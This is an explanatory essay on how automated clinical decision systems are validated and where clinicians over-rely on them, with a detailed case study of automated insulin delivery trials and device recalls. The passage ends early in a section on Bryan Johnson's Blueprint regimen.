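# Handing health decisions to algorithms: how automated clinical protocols are tested and where people over-rely on them

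## What it means to let an algorithm decide, and how such systems are tested

An automated clinical protocol is a set of rules that turns a person's health data into a treatment decision or an instruction. Specialists write some of these rules by hand, as when a hospital pharmacy puts its dosing table into software. Other rules come from machine learning, in which a computer fits a model to thousands of past records. Doctors and nurses followed protocols on paper long before this software existed. The software differs mainly in how little human attention it needs, since a decision can reach the patient after a glance from a doctor or without a doctor seeing it. Its safety then depends on how well somebody tested the rules beforehand, and on whether the people who could catch an error do so.

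### Steps of delegation

People hand over medical decisions to varying degrees. A home blood-pressure cuff only gives information; its owner, or the owner's doctor, decides what to do about the reading. A prescribing system also gives advice. When a doctor orders a drug that interacts badly with one the patient already takes, the system shows a warning, which the doctor can heed or dismiss. Software that advises a person who then decides is called decision support, and such software is common in ordinary care. According to AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, the most common uses of decision support in outpatient clinics are screening reminders, drug dosing and chronic disease management. AHRQ also counts an ordering screen that limits the doctor's choices as decision support, even if the screen raises no alerts.

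The next level after giving advice is acting unless someone objects. A pharmacy's automatic refill service prepares next month's tablets on schedule unless the patient or the prescriber stops it. At the last level, the system acts without review. An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart's rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds when the rhythm meets its criteria for a dangerous disturbance. Nobody could approve the shock in time. A system that repeatedly measures, decides and acts without approval of each step is called a closed loop.

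A product's label does not determine how much it decides in practice. *Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes how decision support can turn into "decision substitution". A vendor sells a tool as advice, but clinicians under pressure to see more patients adopt its recommendations with little or no assessment. If the reasoning behind a recommendation is too complex to follow during a consultation, they can hardly do otherwise. Regulators also distinguish software that advises a professional from software that acts, but that distinction, too, depends partly on what the professional can realistically check.

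### The ladder of validation

Testing also happens in stages, each closer to real care and usually more expensive than the last. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, describes a typical order. Developers test the system on stored data, then on data from other places and later periods, and then run it silently alongside normal care. Next, they conduct a small study of how clinicians use it, followed by a randomised trial, and they monitor the system after release. Simulation should also be one of the stages, especially for systems that will act on a patient.

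The easiest test to run uses records the developers already hold. They set aside part of the data, build the system on the rest, and measure how well it does on the part they set aside. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto that used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. On a random fifth of the stored data, it scored 0.90 on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen obstructed kidney gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. Random guessing would score 0.50. A good result means that the data contain a usable signal, but the model may still fail with a different scanner or at another hospital. The result may also depend on information that clinicians don't have when they need the prediction. *DEPLOYR*, a paper on running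 models inside live medical records, points out that developers sometimes select their study patients by criteria that can be observed only after the moment of prediction.

External validation repeats the test on patients and sites whose data were not used to build the system. It can reveal that a model relies on practices specific to one hospital. But passing at a second hospital is weak evidence that the system will work at a third, and the test still uses records of care that the system did not influence.

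Records leave a serious gap when testing an algorithm that sets doses, because they show only what happened after the dose the nurse gave, and the algorithm might have chosen a different one. Statisticians can sometimes estimate the missing outcome from past cases, a technique called off-policy evaluation that *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends for choosing between models. Engineers can also simulate patients. They write equations for how a body absorbs and responds to a drug, generate a population of virtual patients, and deliberately introduce problems such as a faulty sensor or a missed meal. This lets them run thousands of trials that would be too dangerous for any ethics committee to permit on people. But the results depend on the accuracy of the equations, and the simulation leaves out any patient behavior its programmers didn't think of.

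In silent running, also called shadow mode, the system produces outputs from live data, but clinicians do not see them. The Toronto team did this from August to December 2020 on 523 kidneys, and the AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, with the model marking every kidney as obstructed. The problem was the file format, which was JPEG for the stored images and PNG for the new ones. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85, and after retraining it reached 0.91 in a second silent trial of 711 kidneys. The team had first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the stored data (35 weeks on average, against 61) and more often had the obstruction on the right side, but adjusting for age and side raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Further tests on the stored images could not have revealed the format problem, because those images were all JPEGs.

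Hospitals do this kind of testing unevenly. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published examples from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most reported accuracy figures, but far fewer checked the outputs against confirmed clinical findings at the site, and relatively few looked at how people would use the tool. Silent trials can provide little information about use because nobody acts on the output. A small early study with clinicians is therefore needed to see whether they misread good predictions or have no time to open them.

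A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to care with or without the system and compares what happens to them. This is the kind of test that can show benefit. *DEPLOYR* points out that the ultimate test of a medical model is its effect on an outcome. An accuracy curve cannot show that effect, because even an accurate alarm achieves nothing if, for example, it sounds after the doctor has begun treatment. But trials are often too small to detect a rare harm, they may rely on a surrogate endpoint (such as a blood marker instead of survival), and they test one version of software that the vendor may since have replaced. Maru and colleagues (2025), in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, found that 83.3% of trials of medical AI took place at a single centre, and that the findings of over 80% of the studies completed between 2010 and 2023 remained undisclosed three years after completion.

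Monitoring after release can detect problems that a trial is too short or too small to reveal. Patients change, laboratories buy new machines, and doctors develop new habits, some of them in response to the system. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched for empirical work on clinical AI after the development stage and found 18 studies. Only some followed a system in live use, and radiology was over-represented. Monitoring results are also hard to interpret because there is usually no comparison group and a useful alarm can look like a false one. If an alarm prompts a treatment that prevents a collapse, the record shows an alarm and no collapse, just as it would after a false alarm.

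The test evidence then goes into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes an AI system for chest X-rays that an NHS team ran in shadow mode. The team used the results to help prepare the safety case that DCB0160, an English standard, requires of organisations introducing health software. Because a safety case applies only to the stated use, evidence that a system gives radiologists good advice does not cover the same system working unsupervised. If a safety case relies on a clinician reviewing each output, it needs evidence that the review works as well as evidence about the software.

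### Automation bias

The evidence on how people check automated systems starts in aviation. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots' vigilance changed as cockpits gained more automated aids. They used the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept an automated output as a shortcut instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes their formal definition, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

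Over-reliance on automated systems can lead to two kinds of error. In a commission error, someone acts on automated advice that is wrong. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a case in which a patient needed Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, but a pharmacy worker accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, as the correct entry in the ordering system. A nurse then noticed that the display on the dispensing cabinet differed from a handwritten entry on the medication record, but trusted the display. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a doctor assumes two drugs are safe together because no interaction warning appeared.

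Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in "glass" cockpits, where screens replace dials, on simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. Around the same time, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley classed over-reliance as misuse of automation and distinguished it from disuse, the neglect of automation that would have helped. The distinction is useful because a doctor who dismisses every alert never makes a commission error but gets no benefit from the alerts. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so a measure of it has to count both.

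*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) is the main medical review of the subject and narrowed 13,821 papers from several fields to 74. Heavy workload, time pressure, complex tasks, experience and trust appeared to affect how far people over-relied on an aid. Possible remedies included training, making users accountable, and presenting information instead of a recommendation. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012), gives a fuller account of the evidence. Most of the studies found that people did better overall with an aid. But when Goddard pooled four medical experiments in which the aid was wrong, the wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). These cases were hard even without the aid. In the raw counts, clinicians went wrong in about 42% of them without it and about 54% with it.

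In four further studies in the thesis, people switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 6% to 11% of cases after consulting an aid. In one of them, correct answers rose from 29% to 50% with the system, while 7% of answers went from right to wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate, about 7%, among 28 pathology experts working with an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) calls it plausible that chatbots worsen the problem, because fluent prose can convey more confidence than the content deserves, but found no study that had tested this directly.

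### How a good average can hide a harm

Overall improvement and new errors can easily coexist, and some arithmetic shows how. Suppose an aid is right in 90% of cases and a doctor working alone in 80%. The doctor accepts 90% of the aid's right advice and 60% of its wrong advice, and otherwise relies on unaided judgement. Suppose also that the two err independently, so that the cases the aid gets wrong are no harder for the doctor than any others. Joint accuracy is then

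0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) + 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.914, or 91.4%.

In a thousand cases, that works out as follows.

| | Doctor alone: right | Doctor with aid: right |
|---|---|---|
| Aid is right (900 cases) | 720 | 882 |
| Aid is wrong (100 cases) | 80 | 32 |
| All 1,000 cases | 800 | 914 |

The doctor does far better with the aid than without it, and slightly better than the aid alone. But where the aid is wrong, the doctor's accuracy drops from 80% to 32%. The average hides this drop because those cases are only a tenth of the total, and the 162 right answers gained elsewhere outweigh the 48 lost. A study that reported only the rise from 80% to 91.4% would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the doctor had become much worse at catching the aid's mistakes.

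That hidden loss matters most when the aid's errors cluster. If the aid is right in a fraction *p* of cases and the doctor's habits stay the same, joint accuracy is 0.98*p* + 0.32(1 − *p*). For a group of patients in whom the aid is right only half the time, joint accuracy is 65%, well below what the doctor would have managed alone. If the group is small, the overall figure barely changes. The doctor would do better without the aid whenever it is right in less than about 73% of cases. In a hospital whose patients or equipment differ from those in the original tests, the aid's accuracy could fall below that level without anyone noticing. In its first silent trial, the Toronto kidney model was right for 26% of kidneys. Doctors would probably soon have stopped believing a tool that flagged every kidney, but a subtler fault might go unnoticed for months.

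Two of the assumptions are questionable. The first is that doctors working alone would score 80% on the cases the aid gets wrong. Those cases are often hard for doctors too, and when they are, doctors alone would score below 80% and the aid would do less additional damage. The second is that a doctor who does not accept the advice is unaffected by it, but advice can shift a judgement without replacing it. Rosbach and colleagues had their experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image, first alone and later with an AI's estimate in view. The AI's estimate carried nearly as much weight in the final answer as the expert's own first estimate.

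An experiment that Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation* shows the same pattern as the arithmetic. Eighty students flew a simulated task in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aided students got 88.67 events right on average, against 83.68 for the unaided students. But on the six events that the aid failed to announce, the aided students missed an average of 2.44, against 0.18 for the unaided. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. They did so even though they underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

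Skitka then tested possible remedies with 144 students. Adding a second crew member did not help, nor did putting the word "Verify" beside each directive or instructing students that they must verify. Teaching them about automation bias cut the number of wrong directives they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omissions. The students worked at a computer, with far less training and far less at stake than a doctor has, so the numbers should not be applied to a hospital ward. Still, the result casts doubt on safety plans that rely only on a second signature and a reminder to check.

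### The case for codified protocols, and the case against

The first argument for writing medical decisions down as rules is consistency. A rule gives the same patient the same dose on a Sunday night as on a Tuesday morning, and when it is wrong, somebody can find the fault and correct it everywhere at once. Software can also bring a specialist's protocol to places that have no specialist, or to patients who would otherwise wait months for one. And it can do tasks that need more constant attention than people can give, such as checking a patient's glucose every five minutes for a year. Janhonen and colleagues, who are wary of the technology, cite a meta-analysis of over 100 controlled trials in which computerised decision support improved both the process of care and patient outcomes.

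However, codified rules spread mistakes as efficiently as good practice. A doctor's bad habit harms only that doctor's patients, but a bad rule repeats the same mistake at every site that installs it, and doctors who have learned to follow it may not provide an independent check. Rules also work only on the data they receive. Janhonen and colleagues give the example of a discharge algorithm that sends a patient home for physical therapy when the patient cannot walk on level ground and lives up several flights of stairs. The data may not mention the stairs, but a nurse who asked about the patient's home would know about them. People also become worse at catching errors in some conditions. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes them as least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks, and when they are at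 the end of a shift. Better software makes the first condition more common and does not improve the other two.

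## Automated insulin delivery: an algorithm that doses a person all day

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the body's cells, so they have to replace it for life. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to confusion, unconsciousness and occasionally death. Too little raises blood glucose, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, and a severe lack can cause diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, within hours. The right dose changes with food, exercise, illness and sleep. People who dose by hand have to work it out several times a day and can't do so while asleep. An automated insulin delivery system recalculates the dose every few minutes, day and night, and delivers it without anyone approving each dose.

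### The parts of the loop

A continuous glucose monitor uses a thin filament under the skin to measure glucose in the fluid between cells, usually every five minutes. Glucose in that fluid lags blood glucose by several minutes, so each reading is slightly out of date. Insulin pumped under the skin takes an hour or more to reach its peak effect and keeps working for several hours. A controller that responded only to the latest reading would keep adding insulin while earlier doses were still taking effect.

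The controller is the software that sets the dose, and it runs on the pump or on a phone. With each new reading, it forecasts the person's glucose level. It also tracks "insulin on board", the insulin that the pump has delivered but the body has not yet used. It uses both to calculate the dose. If the forecast glucose is too low, it reduces or stops the steady background supply (basal insulin). If the forecast is too high, it raises that supply or, in some systems, adds an extra dose (a bolus). It checks each calculated dose against fixed limits because the pump cannot take back insulin it has already delivered.

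Most systems on sale are hybrid closed loops, in which the user enters the grams of carbohydrate in each meal and the system calculates a bolus. The user does this before eating because bread or rice can raise glucose faster than a dose given at the same moment can lower it. The user also replaces the sensor and the infusion set (the tubing and small tube under the skin that carry the insulin), charges the pump and responds to alarms.

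Insulin controllers use three main methods, which commercial products often combine. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control sets the dose from how far glucose is from the target now, how far it has been over recent hours, and how fast it is changing. It needs no detailed model of the body, but it mostly reacts to what has already happened. Model-predictive control uses equations for how glucose responds to insulin and food to forecast the effects of possible dose sequences. It delivers the first dose of the sequence with the best forecast, then repeats the calculation at the next reading. It can act before glucose leaves the safe range, provided the equations fit the person. Fuzzy logic turns clinicians' judgement into rules such as "if glucose is high and rising quickly, give a large correction". A reading can count as partly high, so the dose changes smoothly instead of jumping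 at a threshold.

### One cycle with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers and a much simpler method than any real controller, and it is not a guide to dosing. Suppose that one unit of insulin eventually lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) and that the controller aims for 110. The sensor reads 180, up from 175 five minutes ago, and 0.8 units from an earlier bolus are still active.

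| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rise over the next half-hour | 1 mg/dL a minute × 30, halved because rises tend to slow | +15 mg/dL |
| Expected fall from insulin on board | 0.8 × 50 | −40 mg/dL |
| Forecast | 180 + 15 − 40 | 155 mg/dL |
| Correction needed | (155 − 110) ÷ 50 | 0.9 units |
| Dose after the safety limit | at most 0.3 extra units per cycle | 0.3 units |

The pump delivers 0.3 units on top of the basal supply. Five minutes later a new reading arrives, and the calculation starts again with those 0.3 units added to the insulin on board.

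If the controller ignored insulin on board, its forecast would be 195 and its correction 1.7 units. Without the safety limit, it would deliver roughly the same dose again at each of the next two readings, for a total of about 5 units in ten minutes. That is enough to lower glucose by some 250 mg/dL in a person who started at 180. The limit also has a drawback. If the rise comes from a meal that the person forgot to enter, 0.3 units is far too little, and the controller needs many cycles to catch up.

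### From virtual patients to people at home

An error like that could kill someone, so developers needed a way to find such errors before any patient wore the device. Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova wrote a simulator with 300 virtual adults, adolescents and children whose bodies respond differently to food and insulin. In 2008 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal tests of closed-loop controllers. A team could then test a controller in an afternoon before asking permission to try it on people.

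The simulator is good at ruling out bad controllers, but it gives weaker evidence that a controller is safe. Early versions, for example, kept each virtual person's insulin sensitivity constant through the day, while real people's sensitivity varies.

Supervised studies were the next stage of validation. Researchers first tested closed loops in hospital units, where staff could draw blood and intervene, then in hotels and camps, and eventually in people's homes. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* describes a study near the end of this process, in which 36 adults lived normally for 12 days with a model-predictive system and no remote monitoring. The researchers had made the algorithm less aggressive than their earlier version. Participants' glucose still stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL 69% of the time, compared with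 61% with a pump and sensor that did not adjust doses automatically, and they also spent less time with low glucose.

### Three randomised trials

Most trials of these systems report time in range, the share of time that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Many also report HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months.

Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) led the International Diabetes Closed Loop (iDCL) trial at seven US university centres. It compared Control-IQ, a hybrid system that runs on a Tandem pump, with a sensor-augmented pump, which has a glucose sensor but no automatic control. The 168 participants were aged 14 to 71. Over six months, mean HbA1c fell from 7.40% to 7.06% in the closed-loop group and stayed at about 7.4% in the other, an adjusted difference of 0.33 percentage points. The largest gain in time in range came at 5 a.m., when the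 median was 89% with the loop and 62% without it.

The bionic pancreas gives its user less to do. It is set up with only the user's body weight and adapts from there. At meals the user reports only whether the carbohydrate is usual, more or less than usual, and cannot change a dose. Russell, Beck and Damiano (2022), in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*, tested the device on people aged 6 to 79 at 16 centres. The comparison group kept their existing treatment, which for 30% was a hybrid closed loop. HbA1c fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the bionic pancreas and stayed at 7.7% in the comparison group, an adjusted difference of 0.5 percentage points.

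Patients and volunteers also wrote open-source insulin delivery programs for their own use and published the code, and many people were using them before any large trial. Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022) tested a modified version of one program, AndroidAPS, in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*. The New Zealand-funded trial, known as CREATE, had 97 participants, including 48 children. Of the 97, 44 used the program and the others used a sensor-augmented pump.

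| | iDCL | Bionic pancreas | CREATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (automated / comparison) | 112 / 56 | 219 / 107 | 44 / 53 |
| Length | 26 weeks | 13 weeks | 24 weeks |
| Time in range, automated group | 61% to 71% | 51% to 65% | 61.2% to 71.2% |
| Time in range, comparison group | 59% to 59% | 51% to 54% | 57.7% to 54.5% |
| Adjusted difference | 11 points | 11 points | 14 points |
| Severe hypoglycaemia, events (automated / comparison) | 0 / 0 | 10 / 3 | 0 / 0 |

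A difference of 11 points is about 2.6 more hours a day in range. The three systems work very differently but produced similar results, so having a competent controller probably matters more than which kind it is. Sue Brown, who co-led the iDCL trial, said in a commentary quoted in Drug Topics' *Open source automated insulin delivery systems may lead to glycemic control improvement* that trials of different devices and algorithms consistently reach about 70% to 75% time in range. The bionic pancreas fell short of that, though its users also started lower.

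A weakness of these figures is that, in iDCL and CREATE, the same kind of sensor both guided insulin dosing and measured the main outcome. If a sensor reads too high, the controller lowers true glucose too far, but the recorded time in range still looks fine. HbA1c is measured in a blood sample and doesn't rely on the sensor, so the falls in HbA1c in the iDCL and bionic pancreas trials are independent evidence that average glucose improved.

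None of the trials could give a precise estimate of rare harms. Severe hypoglycaemia occurred at a rate of 17.7 events per 100 person-years with the bionic pancreas and 10.8 with usual care. With only 13 events in total, this difference could easily be chance (P = 0.39), but a real increase is also possible. The iDCL trial recorded no severe events in roughly 56 person-years of closed-loop use, which is still compatible with a true rate of about 5 per 100 person-years. Its comparison group had none either, so the participants were probably at low risk to begin with.

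Counts of less serious adverse events can also mislead when a trial detects or reports them differently in each group. Russell and colleagues recorded 244 in the bionic pancreas group and 10 in the comparison group, mostly high glucose after an infusion set had failed. But their protocol required staff to report such failures only in the bionic pancreas group, which also had extra meters to detect them. Brown and colleagues suspect a similar effect explains why they recorded 17 events in the automated delivery group and 2 in the comparison group.

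The iDCL trial also had a software fault. In March 2019 the investigators suspended the automatic mode for 33 patients, for a median of 14 days, after finding an error that could stop insulin for up to several hours or deliver a wrong bolus on restarting. The error caused no serious adverse events. Every earlier stage of testing had missed it, and patients were using the software at home, but the trial's independent safety board and regular data reviews gave the investigators a good chance of finding it.

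Hardware also affects the results. An earlier three-month trial ran the same algorithm on a mobile phone, and the gain in time in range was only 4.8 percentage points. The two trials differed in other ways, but the gap is a reason to test each complete system rather than rely on results from the same algorithm on other hardware.

### Later evidence, and loops without meal entries

Later studies have mostly confirmed the benefit. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, a 2025 meta-analysis of seven randomised trials, found 11.75 points more time in range and HbA1c lower by 0.38 points, but no significant reduction in low glucose during the day. Another 2025 meta-analysis, *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, covered four trials, all 13 weeks long, so the randomised evidence covers only the beginning of what may be decades of use.

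Trial results also lag behind products. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, published in December 2025, tested Medtronic's MiniMed 670G and 770G in people aged 2 to 80 at 32 sites. The 670G was already on sale in the United States six years earlier, when the iDCL trial appeared.

Much of the evidence on open-source systems comes from ordinary use. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who had started using the open-source program Loop. Their time in range rose from 67% to 73% over six months. *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) found that young people in British Columbia did about as well with open-source systems as with Tandem's commercial one. Neither study assigned people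 at random, and families who assemble their own system are likely to be unusually skilled and attentive. The Loop participants had a mean HbA1c of 6.8% before they began, better than the average in any of the trial groups above. Because open-source systems lacked regulatory approval, doctors had to be willing to learn from their own patients, as ACP's *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* (2023) notes.

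A fully closed loop doses insulin without the user entering meals. This is easier in type 2 diabetes, because most people still make some insulin and severe lows are less common, so it matters less if the controller responds late. In *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* (Daly, Boughton and colleagues, 2023), 26 adults spent eight weeks with a fully closed loop and eight with their usual insulin, in random order. Time in range was about twice as high with the loop. The study was small and took place at one centre, and participants had a lot of room to improve because their mean HbA1c was 9.0% at the start. In type 1 diabetes, meal entries are still hard to drop mainly because insulin acts slowly, and better software can only partly compensate for that.

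### A device made of separate parts

The FDA created a device class for the software itself, the "interoperable automated glycemic controller", when it authorised Control-IQ in 2019. It has matching classes for sensors and pumps that can work with other companies' products. The controller class is for moderate-risk devices and requires evidence of clinical performance, reliable and secure communication with the other parts, and a safe response when communication fails. A company can then replace one part without seeking a new approval for the whole combination.

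This speeds up improvement and lets patients choose a sensor and a pump separately. It also means a loop can fail because of a part its algorithm's developers did not make. In three recent recalls, the dosing algorithm was not at fault.

### A sensor that read too low

On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) warned users that some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could give falsely low readings. The company traced the problem to one production line, which had made about 3 million of the sensors in the United States. By then it had received 736 reports worldwide of severe adverse events potentially associated with the fault, including 57 in the United States, and seven reports of deaths, all in other countries. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, serious injuries had reached 860 by 7 January 2026. The agency put the recall in Class I, its most serious category.

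A person who sees a false low may eat sugar or skip insulin. A closed loop connected to the same sensor would withhold insulin without the user's confirmation. In the worked example above, suppose true glucose is 180 but the sensor reads 120. The forecast is then 95 instead of 155, which is below the target, so the controller cuts basal insulin for someone who needs more. The forecast and dose limits don't prevent this error, because the software withholds insulin as a safety measure. The FDA's total does not separate people on closed loops from people dosing by hand, so it cannot show how often this happened.

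A false low reading is easy for the user to miss. Abbott advised using a finger-prick meter when readings did not match symptoms, but the sign of a false low is that the person feels fine, and many people with long-standing diabetes no longer feel their real lows. The sensors are also meant to replace routine finger-pricks. In the iDCL trial, people on the closed loop took a median of 0.21 finger-prick readings a day, or about one every five days, down from three a day at enrolment. Abbott's internal testing identified the fault, and for most users a factory check was probably the only one likely to catch it.

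### An app that drained the pump

Tandem released version 2.7 of t:connect, an iPhone app that displays information from its insulin pump and offers limited control over it, on 12 February 2024. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* reports that the app repeatedly crashed and the phone's operating system restarted it. Each restart added Bluetooth traffic, which drained the pump's battery until the pump could shut down and stop delivering insulin. The recall covered 85,863 devices, and by 15 April the agency had received 224 reports of injury and none of death. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:connect mobile app* (2024) lists the app under the device class for pumps that accept an outside controller.

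The pump's low-battery alert was the user's main warning, and it could come in the middle of the night. Tandem told customers to charge the pump before going to sleep. A copy of the alert could also appear on the phone, but Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) says these notifications arrive only if the user has enabled them and the app is running, and the app kept crashing. After the first repair, in March, some users' batteries continued to run down, and Tandem released another version on 20 August. That month Tandem counted 107 confirmed adverse events, including two hospitalisations. This is lower than the FDA's earlier figure, at least partly because Tandem counted only confirmed high glucose or events that needed medical intervention.

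The 224 reports amount to about one for every 380 devices. Even if the iDCL trial had used the faulty app, a group of 112 users would most likely have had no injuries from it. A fault this rare is usually found only after release, and only if people report it.

### A decimal point that disappeared

Insulet's Omnipod 5 is a hybrid closed-loop system. Its phone app has a bolus calculator that suggests a dose based on the carbohydrates entered, the glucose level and its trend, the insulin on board and the user's settings. The user can change the suggested dose. According to the FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*, the calculator in the Android version ignored a decimal point if it was the first character typed. A user who typed ".2" for 0.2 units would see 2 units on the screen, and ".20" could become 20, so the dose could be 10 to 100 times what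 the user intended.

Here the user could have caught the mistake, because the app showed the wrong number again on a confirmation screen. Insulet's *Medical Device Correction* (2023) indicates that the company learned of the fault from users. Two people reported injuries, out of 28,919 recalled installations, so most users who encountered the fault may well have spotted it. But a confirmation screen offers little protection to someone who has correctly confirmed a thousand doses. Skitka's students followed wrong directives even with the word "Verify" beside each one, and a person about to eat has less reason to be suspicious than a student in an experiment. A cap on the size of a single bolus would be more dependable, although a cap high enough for a big meal would still allow 2 units.

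Insulet repaired the Android app in December 2023. In May 2025 it warned iPhone users that their version did not recognise a comma as a decimal separator, so 0.1 units could become 1, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025). That September, another FDA record, also titled *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025), described a different iPhone fault. The app could enter a digit twice if a user held a finger on the entry field to magnify it while pressing a number. The three errors had different technical causes, but in each case the app altered a number and the user was the last person who could catch the error.

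### What users stop doing

Good automation removes work, but some of that work also served as a check. Meals are the most common example. If a user of a hybrid system forgets to enter lunch, the controller responds only after glucose rises, and it adds insulin in small steps, so glucose stays high for hours. If the user then enters the whole meal an hour late, glucose may fall too low because the meal bolus adds to the corrections already given. The bionic pancreas makes meals easier to enter, but users still have to remember to enter them.

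Alarms are another weak point. They are essential when a sensor fails or a battery runs down, but a person woken by several unnecessary alarms has good reason to silence the next. People also need to notice when an infusion set is blocked or dislodged, because this can make the controller's calculations wrong. The pump records insulin that never enters the body, and the controller counts it as insulin on board and may hold back further doses while glucose rises. The only case of ketoacidosis in the iDCL trial followed an infusion set failure, as did a child's case during an extension of the bionic pancreas trial, which *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association* summarises.

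When glucose data stop arriving, many hybrid systems return to a basal rate that the user and doctor programmed in advance. This is usually safe for a few hours, but it leaves all corrections to the user. The bionic pancreas continues with a basal pattern it has learned and makes corrections only if the user enters finger-prick readings. It delivered insulin automatically for a median of 96% of the trial but had sensor data for only 89%, so it spent some of that time dosing without current sensor readings.

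During longer breakdowns, people need skills they may have stopped practising. Tandem's instructions require users to be able to count carbohydrates and "maintain sufficient diabetes self-care skills". After years with a reliable loop, some will have lost these skills, and a child who starts on a bionic pancreas may never learn them. The trials' main outcomes were glucose levels and adverse events, which don't measure how well someone would manage a week of injections after the device breaks. People sometimes need additional treatment even while the device is working. During the bionic pancreas trial, two children had prolonged high glucose while the device was already giving the most insulin its algorithm allowed, and they were prescribed a long-acting insulin as well.

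### Why glucose suits automation

Several features of insulin dosing make it unusually safe to automate. The controller gets feedback within minutes, so it can correct a slightly wrong dose before much harm occurs. Doctors broadly agree on a numerical target. Designers can set hard limits on each dose, and when the right dose is uncertain, withholding insulin is fairly safe for a short time. No one can adjust insulin every five minutes through the night, and a person who had to approve 288 doses a day would soon approve them without looking. Together with the randomised trials, these features make a strong case for letting the software act without approval of each dose.

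The argument depends on the measurement being right. Feedback corrects errors in the dose, but if the sensor is wrong, the controller keeps giving the wrong treatment for as long as that sensor stays in place. The argument also applies only to what the loop measures. Time in range and HbA1c are surrogate endpoints, though good ones, because earlier long-term trials showed that lowering average glucose reduces damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. The controller gets no comparable signal about the wearer's kidneys, or about whether the wearer has become afraid to sleep without the device. Most other treatments lack even a fast signal like the glucose reading. A patient who takes a daily pill to prevent a heart attack gets no reading five minutes later that shows whether the dose was right, and may never find out.

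## Bryan Johnson's Blueprint: a daily regimen set by measurements of one person

Bryan Johnson is an American entrepreneur who sold his payments company, Braintree, to PayPal for $800 million in 2013 and now spends about $2 million a year trying to slow his ageing. His regimen, which he calls Blueprint, sets when he sleeps, what he eats, how he exercises and which supplements and drugs he takes. Unlike an insulin pump's controller, Johnson cannot measure whether he is reaching his goal, a longer life, so he measures many other things and adjusts the regimen to improve them.

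### What the algorithm is

An August 2024 version of Blueprint's home page, *Don't Die*, describes the regimen as "an algorithm that takes better care of me than I can myself". *Tech CEO who takes 61 pills a day* (Pastis, 2023) reports that Johnson got up at 4:30 a.m., went to bed at 8:30 p.m. and followed a schedule for every hour in between, based on published science and constant monitoring of his body. He also gave up a daily three ounces of red wine to meet his targets (Fortune, 2023). By October 2026 he was taking 30 pills a day, down from 61.

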